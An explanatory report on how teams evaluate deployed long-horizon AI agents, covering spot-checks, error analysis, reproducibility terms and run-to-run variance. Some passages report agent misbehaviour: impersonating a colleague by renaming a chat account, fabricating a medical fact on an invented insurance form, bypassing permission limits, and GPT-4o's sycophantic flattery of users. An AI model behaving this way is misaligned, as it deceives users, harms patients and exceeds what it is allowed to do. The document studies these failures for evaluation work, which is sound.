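# Reproducible evaluation of deployed long-horizon AI agents, and why teams rely on manual spot-checks

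## What it means to evaluate a deployed long-horizon agent reproducibly

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to write and repair code, answer customers, do research and operate office software, and a single task can take dozens or thousands of steps. Before releasing an agent or a new version of one, a company has to judge whether it works well enough. An evaluation tests this by giving the agent tasks under known conditions and having a person or program score the results. The evaluation is reproducible if another team could repeat it from its records and reach the same conclusion within a stated margin of error.

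Many teams rely on spot-checks instead, in which a person reads a small number of runs without a fixed sample, written criteria or a stated error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which human judgement, whether casual or systematic, was the main form of evaluation for 74% of 86 deployed systems.

### An agent that requests insurance approval

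Many health insurers pay for an expensive treatment only if they have approved it beforehand, and the clinic must send a request showing why the patient qualifies. In an invented example, a company that prepares these requests for clinics uses an agent to do the work. One order is for a costly arthritis drug, which the insurer covers only for patients who have already tried two cheaper ones. The agent needs about 60 actions: 24 to read the patient's file, 16 to query the insurer's policy rules, 14 to fill in a draft form, five to write to the clinic about gaps in the file, and one to submit the form through the insurer's website.

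The actions depend on one another. If the agent misreads a date at action 10 and mistakes a current prescription for one that failed, the error can remain in its notes for 50 actions and then appear on the submitted form.

### The parts of a test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, defines several useful terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Here, that means one patient's file, one doctor's order, and the conditions a good request has to meet. Each attempt at the task is a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and tool result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. The transcript and outcome can differ, as when the agent's last message is "request submitted" but the insurer's website has no request.

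A grader is whatever scores the trial, and one task can have several. Code can check whether a request exists under the right patient number. An LLM judge, which is a language model used as a grader, can compare the clinical statements on the form with the file. A nurse can do the same, more slowly. Test cases don't involve a real clinic, so another language model, called the simulated user, may have to write the clinic's replies. Teams usually group tasks into suites. A regression suite is a fixed set that a team reruns after each change to see whether anything that worked has broken.

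The software around the model is the harness. It builds the text that the model receives at each step, runs the tool calls, tracks state and decides when to stop. Usage differs on whether it belongs to the agent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, keep the word "agent" for the model and its prompting, which is handy for asking how much the harness contributes. Anthropic counts model and harness together, and for a release decision that is the better usage, because the company releases both. Suppose an engineer changes the harness so that it passes on only the last two years of a patient's file. The model is the same as before, but the agent is a different one, and yesterday's score no longer applies to it. (An "evaluation harness", in Anthropic's terms, is a separate piece of software that runs the tests and collects the scores.)

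An evaluation needs to test the whole run. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Henry, 2026) uses the term "scope invalidity" for an evaluation that assesses single outputs when the deployed system works through a sequence of many steps. The company could ask its agent 500 separate questions about policy rules, get 500 right answers, and still not know whether the agent will apply the right rule from action 20 when it fills in the form at action 60.

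### What makes a task long

A task's length can be measured in several ways, and the results differ. Counting the steps an agent takes mixes the demands of the task with the failings of the agent, because a clumsy agent takes more steps than a good one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions with which an optimal policy could complete it. In the paper's example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many clicks a given agent needs. Wang, Wen and colleagues likewise separate the required horizon from the realised one, since repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty.

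Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and their number tracks how much computation a run uses. Token use grows faster than the number of steps, because a simple harness sends the whole history back to the model at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 60,000 tokens over 60 steps, or about 1.8 million. Over 120 steps it reads about 7.3 million, roughly four times as many.

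*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) argues against measuring work in hours, because clock time mixes the model's speed with the grader's running time and other overhead, and several agents in parallel can use far more computation in an hour than one agent can. Hours can also pass with no computation, as when the insurance agent waits a day for the clinic to reply.

An evaluation needs to count changes to outside systems separately. The insurance run made six, the five messages and the submission, and the company cannot take any of them back. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for an answer until the run ended. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the damage came from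 its only two external changes, the renamed account and the misdirected message.

The last measure of length is human-equivalent time, the time a human expert would need for the same task. *Work Agents* (2026) explains that the evaluation group METR measures length this way and then estimates the length at which an agent reaches a given success rate. Human-equivalent time measures how demanding the work is, but two tasks of one human hour each can still differ widely in tokens and in external changes.

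No single count can therefore define a long-horizon task. Wang, Wen and colleagues instead call a task long-horizon if its result depends on keeping state, managing dependencies or recovering from errors over many interactions. By that definition, the insurance agent's 60 actions qualify, but 500 independent look-ups do not. A long task also doesn't require a model that can take in a lot of text at once. Chen and colleagues treat horizon as a property of the task, context length as a property of the model, and long-term memory as a property of the whole system. A harness can complete a long task with a short context by summarising as it goes, though the summaries may omit an important fact.

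### What the agent must achieve and what it may do

"The agent submitted the request" is a poor success criterion because it leaves out most of what the clinic, the patient and the insurer care about. Wang, Wen and colleagues specify a task as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is the goal, I the invariants, A the authorised actions and B the budget.

| Part | Meaning | For the insurance agent |
|---|---|---|
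| G, goal | A condition on the final state | The insurer's website holds exactly one request, for the right patient and drug, with every required field complete and every required document attached |
| I, invariants | Conditions that must hold throughout the run | Every clinical statement on the form or in a message has a source in the patient's file or the clinic's replies; patient data goes only to that patient's clinic and insurer |
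| A, authorised actions | Everything the agent may do | Read this patient's file, query the policy rules, write to the clinic that placed the order, edit the draft form, submit it once, hand the case to an employee |
| B, budget | Limits on resources | 90 actions, five million tokens, two working days |

Editing a patient's file is not in A, and neither is opening the file of anyone else.

A run is a sequence of states, actions and observations, from a starting state x₀ to a final state x_T. The agent completes the task if x_T satisfies G. It completes the task within the rules if every action also belongs to A and every invariant holds wherever it applies. Safe termination is a separate result, in which the agent gives up or hands the task over in a way the specification allows.

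Suppose the file has no record of a second cheaper drug. One agent writes "failed after 12 weeks" in the field and submits the form. The form is complete and G holds, but the agent has made up a medical fact. Another agent asks the clinic twice, gets no answer, and passes the case to an employee with a note on what is missing. G is false, but the run ended as it should. Small errors along the way, such as a badly formed query that the agent corrects on the next try, need not count against an agent because they harm nobody. Sending a patient's file to the wrong clinic is a safety failure, even if the insurer approves the drug.

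The draft maturity scale from MLCommons (2026), a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, makes a similar division. Level R1 means that a system can solve the task, and R2 is the first level that covers whether the agent stays within its boundaries. Safe stops also need their own column in the results, because counting every handover as a failure favours an agent that invents the missing drug, while counting every handover as a success means an agent can do well by handing over everything. Wang, Wen and colleagues advise evaluators to count every attempted task and to report completions, policy failures, escalations and timeouts separately.

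### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

Suppose the company finds that its agent completes 91% of test requests within the rules, and its policy is to release at 85% or more. The company's engineers can rerun the test. An outside team can rerun it with the company's tasks, software and records, or write new tasks from other patients' files and other insurers' rules and see whether they lead to the same conclusion.

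*Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), defines repeatability as a researcher's own rerun, reproducibility as a rerun by an independent group with the original materials, and replicability as a rerun with independently developed materials. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) similarly ties replicability to new data on the same question, and new tasks are new data in an agent evaluation. Older computing papers can mislead because ACM used to define reproducibility and replicability the other way round, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records.

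If the company's own engineers rerun the evaluation and get the same figure, the first result was not a fluke, but it may still depend on something nobody wrote down, such as a setting on the machine that ran the tests. An outside team working from the records can rule that out if the records are good enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues list the minimum to record: the task, the trial, all versions, the budget, the length of the run, how it ended, and the configuration of the harness, including its prompts, tools, memory and the point at which a human steps in. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) adds complete traces, with the arguments and output of every tool call. Even a perfect reproduction doesn't show whether the 91% holds for patients unlike those in the test, which requires new tasks to check.

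### What should come out the same

Two trials of one task seldom produce the same transcript, because a model's output varies from run to run. The National Academies expect near bitwise agreement from many computational reproductions. An agent evaluation can meet that standard only in its grading, where a second team that applies the same code to the saved transcripts and outcomes should get the same scores. Each new trial is a draw from a distribution, so a team that runs new trials should aim to reproduce that distribution, with its rates of success, rule-breaking and handover on each task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) therefore advises treating such evaluations as experiments and analysing how much their results vary.

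*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) defines an experiment as reproduced if independent investigators follow its documentation and draw the same conclusions, even if their raw results differ. This definition suits deployed long-horizon agents well. Gundersen sees little value in having a second person run the same program on the same hardware, since with an ordinary program only the person running it changes. Rerunning an agent, however, produces new trials and therefore some new evidence.

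Whether two teams reach the same conclusion depends on the decision at stake. If the company measures 91% and the outside team measures 88%, both results clear the 85% bar. Results of 86% and 84% are closer together but lead to opposite decisions. A result therefore has to include its margin of error. ACM likewise requires a second team to obtain a measurement "with stated precision" over multiple trials.

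The choice of summary also matters. Two common ones are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds in 75% of independent trials, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@3 may suit a programmer who can try three patches and keep the one that works. The insurance agent submits only once per patient, so pass@3 would badly overstate how often it succeeds.

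### Five requirements

Shared practice is still young. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice of January 2026 from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Guidance of July 2026 from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves agents out of its scope because they raise further questions about reliability, the design of the harness and the set-up of the test environment. The definitions themselves, though, already imply what a reproducible evaluation of a long-horizon agent needs:

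- Evaluators run each task several times and report rates with a margin of error.
- They fix and record the test conditions, meaning everything besides the task that affects a result: model version, harness, tools, data, computing resources and budget.
- Graders apply written criteria to the outcome and to the actions that led to it, and the evaluators know how often those graders are wrong.
- The tasks resemble the work that the agent will meet in live use, including cases in which it ought to stop.
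- Separate evidence covers severe failures that are too rare to turn up in an ordinary number of trials, such as one patient's file going to another patient's clinic.

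## How teams check agents today, and what manual checks can do

Many companies with agents in live use do not yet meet these requirements. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what they do instead. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. All 20 teams had agents with real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots. The main results come from the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or pilot. The researchers acknowledge that the sample leans towards their own professional networks. They recruited respondents through a Berkeley conference and online course, a developer meetup and social media.

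### What 31 answers can support

The survey's evaluation question asked respondents to tick every method that gave them confidence in the quality of their system's output. Only 31 people with deployed systems answered it. Every survey question was optional, and this one came in a second part that respondents could skip.

| Group of methods | Respondents (of 31) | What the group includes |
|---|---|---|
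| Human checking | 23 (74%) | Expert review, attacks by human testers, crowdsourced ratings, users checking citations |
| Model-based checking | 16 (52%) | LLM judges, models that critique outputs, comparing several answers from one model or from different models |
| Rules | 13 (42%) | Grammar and syntax checks, rules specific to a field |

The survey behind the 74% figure didn't ask respondents which evaluation method they relied on most. A team that runs 500 automatic tests every night and has an expert look at ten of the results would have ticked human checking too. The study's abstract nonetheless gives the figure as the share of systems that "depend primarily on human evaluation", and Wang, Wen and colleagues apply it to all 86 deployed systems.

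The sample is also small, with 31 answers, so sampling error alone gives the 74% figure a range of roughly 57% to 86%. We can safely conclude that most of these teams have people somewhere in their checking, but a gap of three respondents is too small to show whether LLM judges are more common than rules.

Pan and colleagues call the first group "human-in-the-loop", a term that covers two activities. One is testing, in which a specialist marks an agent's results so that the team can decide whether to release it. The other is approving live actions. For example, one interviewed team's agent suggests fixes for software problems, and engineers decide whether to carry them out. If a nurse read every form before the insurance agent submitted it, she would protect those patients. But unless somebody recorded her corrections, the company would not know the agent's error rate or whether this week's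 version was worse than last week's. She also couldn't take back a message the agent had already sent to the clinic.

Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark set (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on user feedback, live monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. Of the other five teams, one built its set from scratch with expert-labelled answers, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. One team used no automatic method and adjusted its agent by hand for each client.

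Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people review outputs. In two of these systems, the judge gives each response a confidence score. Experts review the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores, so the team can notice when the judge is confident but wrong.

### Why teams lack test sets, and how they limit the damage

One of the interviewed teams builds an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval, much like the invented one. Regulated fields such as health have little public data, so this team and one other had to spend months collecting and labelling their own. The insurance team also learns of the agent's mistakes late, when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

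Other teams can't use a shared test because their clients differ too much. For instance, a company that automates customer communication has to fit its agent to each client's private tools and local ways of speaking. Many jobs also have no quick way to check the result. Coding agents are the exception, since teams can compile the code and run tests on it.

Some of these obstacles are easier to get around than others. Without public data there is no ready-made benchmark, but a company usually has its own past cases, and four of the teams turned such material into tests. Clients differ too much for a single test to cover everything, but the requirement to "submit exactly one request, for the right patient" applies at every clinic. Late feedback is the hardest to deal with. Testing on old requests with known decisions helps, although an insurer may have approved a bad request or refused a good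 one.

In the meantime, teams limit what their agents can do. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their system runs at most ten steps before it needs a person's input, and 47% said at most four. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the order of the work in advance and leave the agent to complete each part. Six let their agents read data but not change it, and three run theirs in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the working environment. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but has found that the agent can bypass these limits when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

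These limits partly make up for weak testing, because a person who sees the work every few steps can stop an error before it spreads. They also mean the survey mostly describes agents with short runs. An insurance agent that takes 60 actions without a pause would be in the minority, and checks that work for ten steps may not work for 60.

The survey closed in October 2025, and agents have become more autonomous since then. Newer evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), which examined the code of 157 popular open-source agent projects. It found conventional software tests in 137 projects (87%), but an evaluation, benchmark or adversarial test of any kind in only 78 (50%). Eight projects (5%) had tests built around hostile inputs, such as a web page with planted instructions.

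Conventional tests mostly check the harness's code. For example, the coding agent OpenHands has tests that check whether it deletes old sandboxes properly. Tests like these catch many ordinary bugs, but they can't show whether the model will choose the right action at step 20.

The agent could run commands on the host computer in 148 of the projects, and 137 of those had some form of approval or authorisation control. So, as in the earlier interviews, developers restrict agents more often than they evaluate them. But a public repository doesn't show how well a control works or what tests a company keeps private.

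### Manual checking before agents

People who build language software relied on reading its output well before agents became common. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) surveyed 61 people who worked on text-generation systems, about half of them in universities. Of these, 77% always or often examined outputs by hand, but only 38% of those who did usually followed a formal method. One interviewee described reading many samples and choosing the system that seemed better overall. More respondents considered manual inspection reliable (71%) than automatic metrics (50%).

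*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) found similar habits at Microsoft. The survey was emailed to 12,878 employees and received 332 responses, 182 of them on products that use language models. Among those respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in evaluation, 46.5% said that teams choose metrics ad hoc, and 36.3% reported a lack of proper evaluation mechanisms. About half had tried LLM judges, but only a third had set up clear rubrics and scoring, so some had tried LLM judges without clear criteria. The response rate was below 3%, so these figures are only a rough guide even to practice at Microsoft.

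*Results-Actionability Gap*, a more recent interview study by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), misreports both surveys, and readers may meet the same errors elsewhere. It gives 76.6% as the share of teams' effort that goes into manual testing, and 36.3% as the share of teams that do have proper mechanisms. It also states that 77% of Zhou's respondents evaluate mainly to report results in papers, though they named this as only one of their goals.

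The study's own interviews are more useful. Between February and May 2025, its first author spoke to 19 people who build products on existing language models, in organisations from tiny start-ups to large corporations. Twelve began their evaluations with what they called "vibe checks", trying the product informally to see how it felt. Only three could explain at all clearly what they did.

The study's main finding, which gives it its title, is that 17 of the 19 had evaluation results they could not turn into improvements. One reason is that the results are vague. A tester told one team that the training chatbot it was building sounded patronising, which the developers hadn't noticed. They believed her, but they couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its answers. Another reason is that many components interact. One interviewee pointed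 out that a score of 4.6 out of ten is little help to a team that doesn't know what caused it. At another company, nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product over a poor score.

Long runs make faults harder to trace, because a fault on the final form may have begun 50 actions earlier. Reading the transcript can help people find where it began, but how much it helps depends on how they read it.

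### A spot-check, step by step

Suppose an engineer shortens the insurance agent's instructions and wants to know whether it still works. A typical spot-check would go like this:

1. She picks five orders to try. They are the latest in the queue, or ones she remembers from earlier debugging.
2. She runs the agent once on each.
3. She opens the finished forms and looks up anything odd in the patient's file. At 1,000 tokens a step, a transcript of 60 steps has about 45,000 words and would take some three hours to read, so she skims it or leaves it closed.
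4. She decides whether each form looks right. Her criteria are in her head, and they may shift between the first form and the fifth.
5. If a form is wrong, she edits the instructions and tries that order again. If all five look fine, she tells her colleagues so, and the company releases the new version.

This check is quick, and it may be enough early in a project. Anthropic observes that teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing and intuition, and that early changes often have effects large enough to see in a small sample. But the check leaves no record of the orders, the criteria or the parts of each run that nobody read. Also, when the engineer reruns only the failed order in step 5, she won't notice if her correction has broken one of the other four.

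Some informal checks are more careful than this. In the study by van der Maden and colleagues, a designer building a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, judged whether a real person would say the lines, and entered marks in a large spreadsheet. The marks were subjective, but they let her compare one prompt with another. A data scientist in the same study used informal prompting only to learn what to look for. He then generated a larger set of responses, with different models and settings, for users to rate.

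### From spot-checks to error analysis

In the disciplined version, which practitioners call error analysis, people read a fixed number of transcripts, label the errors and turn them into tests. The insurance company could do it as follows:

1. It draws 100 transcripts at random from last month's live runs and keeps a list of them. If it adds runs that led to complaints, it counts those separately, since they would inflate the error rate.
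2. A nurse who knows the insurers' rules reads each run and notes the first action that went wrong. Later errors may only be consequences of that one.
3. She and an engineer group the notes under labels with written definitions, such as "took the date of a repeat prescription for the start of treatment". They then go through the transcripts again with the final labels, and a second reader labels some of them independently to see whether the definitions are clear.
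4. They count. Suppose 14 of the 100 runs contain a fault, and seven of those involve a misread date, four a missing document and three a medical statement without a source.
5. They write test tasks for each label. For the dates, they prepare patient files in which the two dates differ, together with the correct form and a grader that compares the two.
6. Engineers change one thing at a time and rerun all the tasks after each change. The tasks stay in the regression suite.

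The company now has an estimated error rate and a list of causes, which the spot-check did not provide. The three unsupported statements are the rarest errors but may deserve attention first, because the agent made up medical facts.

The labels also help with the problem that 17 of the 19 interviewees described. An engineer can work out where to look from a label such as "misread the date of a repeat prescription", but not from an average score. Diagnosing failures this way depends on good records of each run. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a team whose users complained that its system missed easy-to-find information. The team could not tell whether the agent was writing poor queries, choosing poor sources or using broken tools until they began recording each step in live use.

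Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, turn such records into automatic tests of individual components. They replace the model with fixed replies, so that a test gives the same result every time, and then check what the rest of the software does. This is a good way to find faults in the harness, but it can't measure how often the real model misreads a date, because the tests don't run the real model.

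Reading 100 transcripts word for word for error analysis would take the nurse about 300 hours, so in practice she would start from the finished form and work back to the source of each entry. Better software for viewing transcripts also helps, and Anthropic has built its own. The company recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and from the checks a team already makes by hand before each release. A task is ready when two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. The set should include cases where the agent should not take a given action, because a team that tests only whether its agent searches the web when it should may end up with one that searches all the time.

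Three products show how teams have made this move:

- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developed quickly at first on feedback from employees and outside users. Its team later added evaluations, initially for narrow matters such as concise answers and file edits, and then for broader faults such as over-engineering, where the agent builds more than the task needs.
- Descript makes an agent that edits video. Its team began with manual grading against three aims: don't break things, do what the user asked, and do it well. LLM judges now apply criteria that the product team wrote, and people check the judges from time to time. One suite measures quality, and a separate one looks for regressions.
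- Bolt builds apps from users' descriptions. Its team started on evaluations only after the agent had many users, and built a system in three months. The system analyses the code, sends other agents to try out the finished apps in a browser, and uses LLM judges to see whether the agent followed instructions.

The cases show that a team can make the change early or late, and Bolt's three months give a rough idea of how long it takes. The cases don't measure how much the change improved the products. All three accounts come from Anthropic, which sells the models behind many agents and chose the examples.

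### What reading finds that scores miss

A score alone doesn't show whether the test is faulty. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at the company then looked into the failures. The grader had rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After the company fixed these faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. The new harness accounts for some of the increase, but the first score was still a serious underestimate of the agent's ability.

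Faulty tests can also reward the wrong behaviour. The evaluation group METR found that some of its tasks asked agents to reach a certain score while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that stopped at the stated target therefore did worse than models that ignored it. In another benchmark, Opus 4.5 had to book a flight under an airline's rules and found a loophole that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader marked this as a failure. People need to judge whether a company would want its agent to use such a loophole, and they can only do that if somebody reads the run. Anthropic therefore doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts.

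Reading can also reveal a fault that nobody has written a test for. In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Offline tests looked good and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company admits that its release process had no test for sycophancy and that it was wrong to let the favourable numbers outweigh the testers' doubts.

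The testers were right to be uneasy, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, so the decision-makers were weighing a vague impression against seemingly solid figures. Before release, the company could have turned that impression into a measurement, for example by collecting 50 conversations in which a user proposes something rash and counting how often the old and new versions encouraged it.

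### Why impressions are hard to compare

Many users have had a similar experience on a smaller scale. For *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people, most of them technical users who work with AI daily, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The respondents were volunteers from social media, but the result fits what the interview studies found. The researchers also note that findings from informal testing are hard to compare or apply elsewhere, because people try different tasks and judge them by different standards.

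In an experiment from the same paper, a model rewrote standard programming problems as a particular kind of user might phrase them, and LLM judges compared two models' answers from that user's point of view. For a beginner, the win rate in the comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o was 9% on the original problems and 94% on the personalised ones, which reversed the preference. With neutral rewording, it was 8%. The experiment used single answers and simulated users, so it can't show how large the effect would be for agents. But it suggests that two careful people could try the same pair of models and reach opposite conclusions.

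A reviewer may also judge an agent's output differently from a user. One interviewee told van der Maden and colleagues about test sessions in which the model did something only loosely related to the request. The engineers thought this was a bug, but the user was delighted. A reviewer's standards vary because people get tired, and reviewers seldom check every kind of case.

Van der Maden and colleagues nevertheless argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic rather than try to replace them. They point out that a general-purpose model has to serve a specific product, that many outputs have no single right answer, and that familiar metrics often don't show what to change. These are good reasons to have people read outputs, but they don't justify doing without a sample or written criteria. They also advise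 teams to decide early how to detect likely failures, write down observations, and change one component at a time, which moves teams towards error analysis.

Written criteria matter most when a team has to choose between two versions. If the insurance company's nurse reads five runs of the old version in March and five runs of the new one in April, the orders will differ, and the nurse may have become stricter. Even five runs without a failure would be weak evidence, because an agent that fails one run in ten will pass all five 59% of the time. To compare the versions by reading, the company would have to give both the same orders, run each order several times, and hide from the nurse which version filled in each form.

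## How much results vary between runs, and how many runs are needed

An agent can pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next, even though neither the agent nor the task has changed. A company that runs each task only once may therefore mistake a lucky run for a better version of the agent. To decide how many trials it needs, the company has to know how much results vary between tasks and between trials of the same task.

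### Why two runs of the same task differ

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so two runs with the same input should in theory be identical.

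In practice, runs at temperature 0 still differ. Computers round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. Companies that host models process users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a difference this small can change which one the software picks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) point out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that temperature 0 removes the random draw but not these numerical effects.

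Tools also add variation. A policy query that takes the insurance agent two seconds in one run may time out in another, and the agent may then continue without the rule it was looking up. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* limited each question to 120 seconds and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so a slow search service could lower the score. Simulated users also word their replies differently each time.

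Any difference between runs can grow, because everything the model writes becomes part of its input for the next token. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs and found that they usually diverged within the first 1% of the transcript. For one coding model, the median first difference came at token 5 at its normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair at temperature 0, the agent had to add a method to the web framework Django, and the two runs were identical for 93 tokens. In one run, the agent then searched only the file it assumed was right, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory and succeeded. The difference at token 94 may not have caused the failure, because the runs had many later chances to differ.

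### How far scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests for the solutions. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, which produced 60,000 transcripts. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A gain of two or three points between single runs, which many papers report as progress, can therefore be noise.

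Temperature 0 did not narrow the spread in any combination. It also cut the score of one agent, DeepSWE, from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a team that chooses this setting for repeatability may test a worse agent than the one it plans to release.

All three models were open-weight and weaker than today's best, so the size of the spread may not carry over to stronger agents. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took*, a post from a vendor of evaluation software, gives a smaller example with a more capable model, Qwen3.7 Max. Two identical runs on the same 500 tasks scored 70.6% and 72.8%. Between the runs, 53 tasks changed verdict, 32 from fail to pass and 21 from pass to fail, so most of the changes cancelled out in the total. Some of the changes may have come from faults such as timed-out requests rather than from the model.

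### Success once and success every time

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks in every run or on different ones. For example, Agents A and B could both succeed in 80% of trials if A has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task, while B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, success in a single trial | 80% | 80% |
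| pass@5, at least one success in five trials | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5, five successes in five trials | 33% | 80% |

Agent B is easier to manage because the company can find out which kinds of order it fails on and send those to an employee, whereas Agent A's next failure could affect any patient. The company can't distinguish the two agents by running each task only once.

To estimate these measures, a team runs each task K times and counts the successes, c. Writing C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r items from n, the estimates for a single task are:

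- pass@k = 1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(K, k)

The team then averages these estimates over all tasks. With eight successes in ten trials, the estimate of pass^5 is C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 56/252, or 22%. The shortcut of computing 0.8⁵ gives 33%, but it overestimates pass^5 on average. If the true success rate is 80%, the shortcut applied to ten trials averages 41%, because a lucky count raises the fifth power by more than an unlucky count lowers it. The formula with C(c, k) averages the correct 33%, though its estimate for a single task can be far off.

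Real agents fall between A and B. DeepSWE, run in the harness used to train it, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Its pass^5 would have been about 0.5% (0.344⁵) if it had the same chance of success on every task, and 34.4% if it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest.

Variation between runs can matter when a company chooses between newer models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 invented business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each task ran 20 times, and code checked the final state of the database.

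| Model | Success in a single trial | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same pass rate in single trials, but the number of tasks passed in every trial was nearly twice as high for Opus. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ even more. These task counts are a better basis for comparison than the paper's pass^20 percentages, which appear to mix the two ways of estimating. Kimi-K3 would still look best to a user who can retry until an attempt succeeds, since it failed all 20 attempts on only 31 tasks.

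Inconsistency also affects easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

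The questions needed no tools, and Kelly and colleagues chose them partly because some model had already failed them, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary agent work. They do show that requiring consistency can widen a small gap between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on full groups.

### Longer tasks and the per-step shortcut

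A long task gives an agent more chances to fail. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. They ran 23,392 trials in two harnesses. In the simpler harness, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 59.8% at five to 30 minutes and 50.5% at 30 minutes to two hours. It was 52.1% on tasks of more than two hours.

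The decline depended heavily on the type of work. With partial credit for partly finished tasks, software scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest task groups, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person the same time need 15 to 25. Each trial was also limited to 120,000 input tokens, so some failures on long tasks may reflect the limit rather than the agent's ability.

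People often estimate how a task's length affects success by raising a per-step success rate to the number of steps. LayerLens, for example, calculates that an agent with a 98% chance of getting each of 30 steps right will finish 54.5% of its runs. For the insurance agent's 60 actions, the same calculation gives 30%.

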